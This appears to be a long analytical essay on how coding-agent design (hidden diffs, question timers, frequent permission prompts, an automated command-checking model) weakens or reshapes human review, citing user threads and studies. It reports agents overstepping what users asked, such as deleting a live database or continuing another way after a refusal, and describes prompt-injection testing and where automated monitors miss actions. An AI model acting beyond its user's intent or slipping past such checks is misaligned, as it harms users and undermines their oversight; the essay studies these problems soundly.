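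The toggle also had a different name from the feature people wanted to turn off. A pop-up offered users "Auto Keep", and at least one person switched it on by accident, as *How to disable auto-keep* records. Searching the settings for "auto keep" then turned up nothing, because users had to turn Auto Keep off by turning on a setting called Inline Diffs. In *Auto Applying feature missing*, a user reported spending more than three hours on the problem and solving it only by comparing every option with those of another installation. Staff admitted in *Not able to find the toggle to turn off the auto keep feature* that the naming was confusing. They gave much the same explanation in many threads, but the toggle still had its old name in a version built in late July.

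Automatic keeping can be convenient, but some people in these threads had switched it on by accident or couldn't find how to turn it off. The pop-up comes closest to a dark pattern in the Cursor case, because the company knew that users were stuck in a mode that hid the review controls. Nothing in the threads suggests that anyone at Cursor wanted them stuck. Two teams choosing different names for one feature is an ordinary mistake, though this one lasted too long.

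The new Agents Window was awkward even for experienced users. In *Code review specific to the agent thread*, bernatfortet described running separate agents on the visual design and the server code, and wanting to see which files each had changed. The Agents Window mixed the files together. When the older window also began to miss files or mark them as already reviewed, bernatfortet called this a regression that "nudges people to blindly accept code".

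These threads show that the designs existed and annoyed people, but not how many users stopped reviewing. The main bug thread had 386 likes by the time staff pointed other users to it, which is a lot for a forum but very few compared with Cursor's whole user base. People who complain about missing diffs are also the most likely to read diffs, and they seem to have kept checking by slower means, such as Git. The greater concern is users who never noticed the change, since they would not have complained about it on a forum.

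### Changes too large to read

A complete diff is little use if nobody has time to read it. At ten lines a minute, the 1,181 added lines behind that Review button would take about two hours to read. If a change of that size has a 50% chance of containing an error, with the same 60% detection rate and 200-minute loss as before, reading all of it would save an average of 60 minutes, about half the time it takes.

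Reading part of the code might be worth the time. If 100 of the lines calculate prices and carry half of the risk, reading them takes 10 minutes and is worth 30. But the programmer has to know which 100 lines to read, and a button with two totals on it doesn't show which ones they are. The old per-change view divided the work into pieces that a person could judge separately. Smaller changes would also help.

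Reviewers on shared projects can refuse a change because of its size. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml, for example, turned down an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines because nobody had time to review it (Osmani, 2026, *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*). The person who sends such a change has spent little effort on it and asks others to spend a great deal. Osmani describes submitting a pull request without evidence that it works as "moving work downstream". A programmer working alone with an agent has no other reviewer who can refuse the change.

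### Questions that stop waiting for an answer

Besides asking for permission, agents sometimes stop mid-task to ask the user a question, such as which of two database designs to use. Answering is often the user's best chance to catch a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it.

On 1 July 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, which no longer waited indefinitely for users to answer these questions. The fullest timeline is in nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion piece based on the developer Olaf Alders's analysis of the program. If the user didn't respond within 60 seconds, Claude Code sent the model a message that the user might be away and that it should use its best judgement. A countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered only half of a multi-part question by then, Claude Code submitted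 that half and the model guessed the rest. The release notes didn't mention this change.

The headline overstates what happened, because the timer did not apply to permission prompts or plan approvals, and the agent still had to wait for those. But for people who run Claude Code with permission prompts switched off, a question may have been the only point at which the agent stopped.

A user filed a complaint on 2 July, and it drew 384 thumbs-ups and 143 comments. Anthropic reversed the default about two days later. According to the release notes for version 2.1.200, question dialogs "no longer auto-continue by default", and users can opt into a timeout. The choices are 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and never.

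Thariq, who made the original change, explained on Hacker News that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good. Thariq apologised and wrote that the timer should have been optional and in the release notes from the start, and that the question tool was never meant as a safety gate, although some users treated it as one. The account is believable, and such designs often arise this way. Engineers who leave agents running for hours notice when an unanswered question stalls a job, but are less likely to notice when the timer runs out on someone who is still reading. One commenter had not yet reached the question when Claude Code accepted an answer to it.

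Whether an agent should carry on without an answer depends on the question, but a 60-second timer applies the same rule to every question. Suppose the agent's guess is right nine times in ten and a wrong guess takes an hour to fix. Guessing then adds an average of 6 minutes of rework, which is much better than leaving the job idle all afternoon. But a one-in-ten chance of a wrong guess is unacceptable if the question is whether to make a change on the test database or the live one.

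Other companies built timers too. In June 2026 a Cursor user reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that the question panel could expire while someone was typing, discard the text and let the agent continue. Staff replied that recent versions no longer did this. The user then tested three cases, including a half-typed answer and an option selected but not yet submitted, and the panel timed out in all of them. Each time, Cursor sent the agent a false message that the user had skipped the questions. Staff agreed that this shouldn't happen and passed the details to the engineers.

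OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also answer its own questions if the user doesn't respond within 60 seconds. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a guide from a company that sells tools for connecting agents to other services, noted that a request for an off switch was still open on 31 July. The timer had improved by September. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, new questions show a countdown that disappears when the user opens the answer box or starts typing. Users can therefore stop the timer while they think, but only if they are there to see the question.

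### Users who want fewer confirmations

Many people find that these tools ask for input too often. Shortly after Anthropic made the Claude Code timer optional, Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, recommended it to readers whose work kept stopping while they were away. One person who replied to Thariq described coming back expecting hours of finished work and finding a question from near the start. OpenAI similarly argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission.

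*[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026) requests one switch in Antigravity that would remove every confirmation, including those for file edits. The user who posted it had chosen the most permissive settings, installed an extension that accepts changes automatically and edited the configuration by hand, yet the editor still required confirmation before every terminal command. Another user traced the problem to a programming error and published a patch. Google's staff thanked that user and filed a feature request.

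On the same forum, users in *Google Antigravity edits code changes and doesnt show the Diffs* had the opposite complaint, that the agent edited files without showing a diff or asking for acceptance. One of them blamed part of the trouble on opening the wrong folder. So Antigravity had faults that produced unwanted confirmations as well as faults that removed wanted ones. A company quietly steering people away from checking would be unlikely to have left the unwanted confirmations in place. Rushed engineering explains both kinds of fault.

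Much of the apparent conflict between users disappears once approval is separated from review. A programmer can reasonably want an agent to work for an hour without interruption and then give a clear, complete account of what it changed. The Cursor user who objected to the 1,181-line button was complaining about having to review everything at once at the end, and did not want to approve every command. A good diff matters more when interruptions are removed, because it may be the only check left.

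By their own account, people do seem to vary their scrutiny according to the terms of the rule. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants said they varied their scrutiny with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the consequences of an action. Trust corresponds roughly to *p*, importance and consequences to *L*, and time pressure to *c*. The participants were volunteers, some from the researchers' own professional networks, and they described their habits from memory.

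### What reaches the shared project

If programmers skip the check in the editor, a colleague may still catch the error in the pull request. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) looked at how often colleagues leave any sign of having checked. They compared three groups of pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period: those written by people alone, those written by people with an AI agent, and those submitted by an agent's own account. They defined owners as people who had written part of a project's code before its first AI-assisted pull request, and divided them into a top and a bottom half by how much they had written.

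The table covers only merged pull requests, and the percentages come from counts published by Gao and colleagues. "No outside feedback" means nobody except the author and automated tools left a comment or review.

| Who made the pull request | No outside feedback | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Top-half owner, without AI | 15% | 2.32 days |
| Top-half owner, with AI | 61% | 1.03 days |
| Non-owner, without AI | 23% | 3.68 days |
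| Non-owner, with AI | 87% | 0.18 days |
| AI agent's own account | 2% | 2.42 days |

Overall, 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no outside feedback, compared with 20% of those that people wrote alone. Among the pull requests made with AI, those from non-owners received the least feedback and merged in a little over four hours. This is surprising because one would expect a project to look hardest at work from people who are new to its code. In the human-only group, non-owners' pull requests did receive slightly more reviews on average than other people's.

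In the last row of the table, nearly all the pull requests from agents' own accounts received human feedback and only 55% merged, so maintainers do not accept AI-written code without scrutiny. Part of the contrast probably comes from how the study counts feedback. It includes comments from the person who gave the agent its task only if the agent's account opened the pull request, because that person then counts as an outsider. A programmer may also have read every line in the editor beforehand, which leaves no trace in the project's records.

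Gao and colleagues did not investigate the causes. They suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy jobs, which need less discussion. A few prolific contributors could also account for much of the result, since 1,797 people made the AI-assisted pull requests and about 24,000 made the human ones. The study can't show overreliance because it didn't measure errors. A lack of comments also doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer can read a pull request and merge it without writing anything. If nobody did look, the contributor's own reading in the editor was the last human check, and an error could go straight into the project if the editor didn't show a diff.

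Lines, in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, reports a benchmark that seems to suggest the opposite. LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones. But pull requests that merge less often can still merge quickly when they do. In Gao and colleagues' data, AI-assisted work from top-half owners merged 73% of the time, against 90% for their unaided work, and took less than half as long. AI-assisted pull requests merged more often than human ones only among non-owners.

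*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers. In it, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. The survey also found that human reviewers can't keep up, a finding that benefits its sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review.

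The other answers suggest that much of this review is shallow. 58% said that they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Two-thirds reported that pull requests had grown. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, said that nobody can read so much line by line, "so people skim". Gill has a product to sell, but people would be likely to skim as reviewing takes more work. Programmers may also misjudge their own reviewing. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, which found that reviewers did not treat code labelled as AI-written the way they said they would.

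Skimming is harmless if people slow down for the dangerous parts, but 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Few of their organisations could tell whether this was causing trouble, because only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked defects that reached users.

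## Why repeated permission prompts stop working

A permission prompt takes much less reading than a diff. It usually shows one command and a few answers, and someone who read it properly could often spot a dangerous deletion in seconds. But a coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always for something harmless, and people get used to saying yes.

### How approving becomes a habit

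Suppose the shop owner's agent asks to list the files in a folder. The owner reads the request, sees nothing wrong and allows it. The agent then asks to run the tests, to search the project for the word "discount" and to run the tests again, and the owner reads and allows each request. By the twentieth, the owner recognises the permission box by its shape and knows that pressing Enter makes it disappear. Reading the requests has never changed the owner's answer, so the owner starts pressing Enter before reading them. When the sixtieth request, to delete the folder with the only copy of last year's orders, appears in the same box, the owner presses Enter before reading it.

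This is habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. The owner may know that such a command is dangerous, and would refuse it if a colleague read it aloud, but that knowledge doesn't help if they press Enter before thinking about what the command does.

Researchers saw the same thing in older kinds of software. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them, and Salerno and colleagues cite research on how people become habituated to browser warnings and security dialogues. Studies of Android phones found that people often overlooked or misunderstood the permissions apps requested. An agent can ask for another permission every few seconds, while a phone app needs only a handful.

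Agents' permission prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble that agents had caused with users' files, and traced 105 of them partly to failures of user review. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval of the agent's actions and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information; some involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file, and the prompt doesn't show that code. Users have less reason to keep reading such prompts when they learn almost nothing from reading them carefully.

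### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic sees the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, although it grants that most of the commands are probably safe.

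If most commands are safe, the approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully people check them. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A perfect reviewer would refuse those ten and approve 99%, while someone who never looks would approve 100%. Claude Code's users approve a smaller share than either, so by this measure they would seem too cautious. The assumed 1% may be close to the real rate. In a separate analysis of agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Some reversible actions are also worth refusing, and many irreversible ones are what the user wanted, but the estimate suggests that a careful person would approve nearly everything too.

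Anthropic contrasts the 97% with what happens when Claude Code presents a plan, which users reject 39% of the time. This shows that users can push back, but they have different reasons to reject a plan. Users ask for changes by choosing the option labelled "No, keep planning", so someone may reject a safe plan because they want the discount on a different page. Plans also come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language, so it is easier to form an opinion about them.

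Users' settings are better evidence that people have given up on the prompts, because people change settings deliberately. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands through without a prompt. Many of these rules are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows practically anything, including deleting files.

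### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to show them a command they should refuse and see how they respond. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research firm for what they thought was a coding study. The testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew the firm was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

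Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model decides whether each command may run. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often each caught commands that the other missed, and the other figures in the following table are calculated from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
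|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automatic check would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the software missed were also hard for people to catch.

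The testers did worse as the sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automatic check did equally well throughout.

As people catch fewer dangerous commands, the prompts can stop being worth their cost. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and would do $2,000 of damage. If people catch 17% of these commands early in a session, each prompt prevents an average of 34 cents of damage. If they catch only 5% later, each prompt prevents 10 cents. An interruption that takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, at $60 an hour, costs about 17 cents, so the prompts would be worth having early in the session but not later.

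Habituation during the session can't fully explain this, though, because the testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even near the beginning. Some may have brought the habit from their normal work. Others may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared.

The testers had little reason to care, since none of their own files or customers were at risk. *L* in the earlier formula was close to zero for them, and they were there to complete a coding task. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for a programmer guarding a live database at work, but that programmer would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the automatic check. The low stakes don't easily explain the decline from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people. Anthropic doesn't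 explain how it decided when each person would see the command. If people who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to see it late, the decline would partly reflect differences between the early and late groups.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results a week before making it the default. Clearly dangerous commands are a fairly easy test for an automatic check. An earlier version of the check did a little worse on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of 52. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an early version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the check missed most of the actions that went too far.

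The experiment's reported results also don't include how often the automatic check blocked harmless commands, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had separately tested the earlier version on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4%. So the check can mostly distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check works better than constantly asking users for confirmation, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

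People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. For another 44 participants, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and asked about the other ten, and this group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

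Nothing was at stake for these participants either, so low stakes alone probably don't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, so participants had little chance to get used to approving everything. They may also have approved some of the extra actions because they liked them. Nearly everyone allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which was only technically overreach. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can use permission prompts reasonably well when the prompts are few and readable and refusals aren't rare. Coding agents usually show many prompts that are hard to read and seldom need refusing.

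### Careful with code, careless with commands

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and found little sign that people who read an agent's code closely also read its requests closely. They asked about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands, changing the settings of live systems and reading files that contain secrets. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one of the seven kinds of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

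Often approving at least one of seven kinds of action without a close look is an easy criterion to meet. For any single kind, the share of respondents who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Some of these approvals were surely sensible, since nobody needs to study a familiar, harmless request. The survey also relied on respondents' own accounts of their habits and didn't cover which actions they had approved in advance through a list in their settings.

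Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful. Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more carelessly, and the difference remained. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers, for six of the seven kinds of action. Habituation could explain this, though a survey taken at one moment can't show that it does.

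Respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive kinds of action without checking them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Commands rarely leave a record that is as easy to check, and only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. A command that somebody approves without reading usually gets no second look, whereas a reviewer may still catch unread code in the pull request.

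Salerno and colleagues asked people why they approve permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and eventually, they said, "I stopped caring". Another complained that an agent is hardly faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third interviewee, who often worked against a deadline, approved requests without much thought to finish on time.

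Some people had better reasons for paying less attention. Several interviewees did so when the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything important. And 76.6% of the survey respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they really do, their habit of approving everything else is fairly safe. But someone who presses Enter without reading won't notice that a request is for a deletion, so they won't slow down for it.

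Refusing can also be frustrating. One interviewee turned down several requests while debugging with Codex, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues note that agents normally look for alternatives, and that this is often useful. But a user who says no and sees the work continue has less reason to think hard about the next request.

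These findings also create a problem for products that learn from past approvals. If someone approved a hundred deletions because they were tired or in a hurry, a product that takes those approvals as a preference will approve the next deletion for them. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users may have stopped reading the prompts because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code usage, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is one stretch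 of work before the agent finishes, asks something or is cut off. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, and it describes how most people supervise a competent colleague. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, because the rate nearly doubled, yet more than nine turns in ten still ran without an interruption.

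People interrupt agents mostly to steer their work. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruptions are therefore good evidence that people are still watching, but weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous command.

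Anthropic mentions two other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more correction. New users started with approval prompts switched on, so some of the change may just be people changing a default they never wanted. People who disliked the tool also probably gave up long before their 750th session, which leaves more trusting users in the data.

Interrupting an agent works well against slow mistakes. If it would spend an hour building the wrong discount page, a user who checks after ten minutes can save most of that hour. Interrupting is nearly useless against very fast mistakes, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds.

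Anthropic uses the study to argue that governments shouldn't require a human to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent that the rule would slow down, but its later experiment supports the point, since testers who approved nearly every dangerous command added little safety.

### The automatic check becomes the default

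Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic check as a preview in March 2026, and the company opened it to all users in July. On 14 August it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since extended the default to every plan, although organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval. In late October it began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

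In auto mode, Claude Code allows edits to files inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. It sends most other actions, including shell commands, to the second model, which makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking. If that decision is to block, the model reviews the action more thoroughly. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

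The case for this default is that the prompts it replaces gave little protection. If people approve six out of seven dangerous commands, the prompts stop few of them and may make people feel safer than they are. Many users had already switched the prompts off and had no check at all. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, give much the same reason for the company's similar Auto-review feature.

The remaining prompts may also work better if there are fewer of them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) imagines two guards for the same agent, one that asks a person about five actions and another that asks about everything, so that by the three-hundredth request the person approves without looking. The second guard nominally provides more oversight but may be less safe. Figures from Anthropic's experiment give a rough estimate of when this happens. If a person catches 17% of dangerous commands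 when prompts are few and 5% when they are many, then asking about only a few commands is safer as long as those few include at least 30% of the dangerous ones, which should be easy for software that caught 89%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own settings, and cautious people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if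 auto mode prevented nothing.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file that it reads. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Nearly all of this resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. The result is therefore weak evidence for the automatic check. Willison worries about less obvious attacks, such as a malicious software package that an agent installs as if it were safe, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

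The first argument against the default is that the software has to guess what the user meant, sometimes without enough information. Anthropic found that when the earlier version let a dangerous action through, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An agent asked to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of the code on the user's own machine, may try to delete the team's shared copies as well. The user knows what they meant and would probably refuse if they read the request. But users rarely read these requests, while the software checks every one.

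*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 permission systems from research papers and open-source projects, and also looks at commercial agents. Michael and Roesner object that the companies have offered automated judgement as the only alternative to constant requests. They criticise automated checks for low transparency and accountability, and note that users can't always control them. It is at least clear who allowed a deletion when a person approves it, but when a model does, the user may not learn that there was a decision until the files are gone.

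People may also get worse at supervising. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures. Someone who sees two requests a week may read both carefully, as Turan would predict, or may no longer follow the work well enough to understand the requests.

Auto mode also discourages a second kind of check, the clarifying question. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask unless the user's instructions call for it. Asking what "old branches" means could have prevented the mistake that the automatic check is likely to miss.

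The argument for the new default seems stronger for clearly dangerous commands. The testers missed 86.4% of them and the automatic check missed 11%, so agents in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the user was worse off. That could happen if people trusted the check enough to give their agents far more work and access, but it would take a big change. The comparison is different for the minority who read every request. Anthropic wrote that switching to the earlier version was "arguably a regression" for them, and it still recommends that people review actions themselves when the stakes are high.

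Whether the new default is a dark pattern depends on how Anthropic treats that minority. An earlier section described a no-questions mode that would stop being fair if a company switched it on for everybody or kept offering it to people who had refused. Anthropic did switch auto mode on for everybody who hadn't chosen a setting, but it shows a notice the first time and asks people with a different setting only once whether they want to change it. A user can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut. However, people who stay with manual approval see the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" on most requests to run a shell command. A tired user sees it dozens of times a day, when it is most tempting. This is a strong push, though toward a mode that probably makes most of them safer.

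### Safe commands and wrong code

These results don't measure whether the code is correct. The automatic check looks for actions that destroy something, leak something or go beyond what the user asked for. If an agent writes code that takes 10% off on the basket page and again on the checkout page, the check doesn't catch the mistake, because both changes are ordinary edits inside the project, which auto mode allows. Anthropic's reason for allowing them is that users can review such edits later through version control, which records each change to a project.

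In principle, manual approval also let users review the code, because Claude Code asked before most edits as well as before commands. Auto mode also removes that opportunity for review. We can't tell from Anthropic's experiment how much review is lost, because it measured only whether people refused a dangerous command. People who had stopped reading commands may have stopped reading edits too, or may still have been reading them closely.

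Removing the prompts could even improve code review if it leaves people with more attention for the code. Half of the respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more tiring were more likely to admit this, but the link was weak, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether tiring supervision leads people to accept such code or the other way round.

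One customer that Anthropic presents as a success is an Adobe team that keeps prices and promotions up to date on the company's website in more than 90 countries. The team's agent builds and verifies the pages in auto mode, then hands finished pull requests to engineers. If the agent gets a price or discount wrong and its own tests miss the error, nothing would trigger the automatic check, and the engineers would have to find the error in the pull request.

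## How polished and confident answers lower scrutiny

An engineer who opens an agent's pull request usually finds tidy code, a fluent description and a statement that the tests passed. All three affect how closely the engineer reads, even if the editor shows every change and places the review button well.

People estimate how likely a piece of work is to be wrong (*p*) partly from how it looks and what comes with it. That makes sense if reassuring features are more common in good work than in bad work. Suppose 20% of an agent's changes contain a serious error, and the agent describes 95% of its good changes and 80% of its bad ones as finished and tested. An engineer who reads that description should lower *p* from 20% to only about 17%. If the agent described just 10% of its bad changes that way, *p* should fall below 3%. But the description is the same in both cases, and the engineer usually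 doesn't know how often the agent gives it to bad changes.

Neatness is often a reasonable clue that a person's work is accurate. A builder who gets the customer's name wrong on a quote may have got the measurements wrong too. Language models write clean sentences and format tables well whether or not the content is right, so neatness is a much weaker clue that their work is accurate.

### Work that looks finished

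Suppose the shop owner asks an assistant how much last year's discounts cost. The assistant builds a dashboard with coloured charts and totals to the cent. The totals include orders that customers later returned. The owner might have asked what the numbers covered if they had come in a rough list, but the dashboard looks like something an accountant has already approved.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for this pattern in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A model recorded which of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with using AI well appeared in each conversation. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations were 5.2 percentage points less likely than users in the rest to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points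 less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

These gaps are large in relative terms because the behaviours are uncommon. Other figures in the index and in Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* imply that users identified missing context in roughly 21% of conversations without artifacts and 16% of those with them, a drop of about a quarter.

Users took more care in other ways when they wanted an artifact. They more often explained their goal (by 14.7 points) and refined the work over several messages (by 9.7 points). Yet they questioned the work less, even though people who refined the work were much more likely to question it across the whole sample.

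But this is a correlation, and Anthropic offers explanations unrelated to polish. Someone designing a birthday invitation has few facts to check. Someone who asks for a discount function can run it, which is a better check than asking Claude to explain itself but doesn't appear in the conversation. The guide calls the pattern "the artifact effect", but the data can't show that artifacts cause it. The sample also left out people who accepted the first answer without replying, and they may check least.

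### Programmers who thought their code was secure

Insecure code usually works, so a programmer can run it, see it work and never suspect a problem. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and had another 14 work without one. Most were students. On four of the five tasks, which included encrypting text and adding a record to a database, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

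Critics of AI assistants often cite this result, but other studies haven't found the same harm. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that those with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Asare and colleagues studied 25 participants, whose solutions to the harder problem were more secure when they had access to GitHub Copilot. Access made no difference on the easier problem.

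Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, in which 159 developers built part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Security didn't differ significantly between the three groups, but more experienced programmers wrote safer code. They chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so the experiment could have missed a small one.

Programmers seem to be overconfident about security with or without an assistant, so their false confidence may not come mainly from the assistant either. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), nobody wrote fully secure code, with or without Copilot, yet most participants were confident in their code. Fewer people with Copilot said their code was insecure (one against three on one task, two against five on the other), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

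People who say they distrust AI don't seem to check its output much more carefully. Most of the 14 developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive work, and one warned that code can "look correct but still be insecure". Yet none of them mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught a security problem without a hint.

### Confidence in the answer and praise for the user

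An assistant might tell a shop owner, "Orders of exactly $100 qualify for the discount." Or it might write, "I think orders of exactly $100 qualify, but I haven't seen how the shop rounds its totals." The owner can tell from the second answer that the rounding needs checking, while the first gives no reason to check anything and would read the same if the assistant had guessed.

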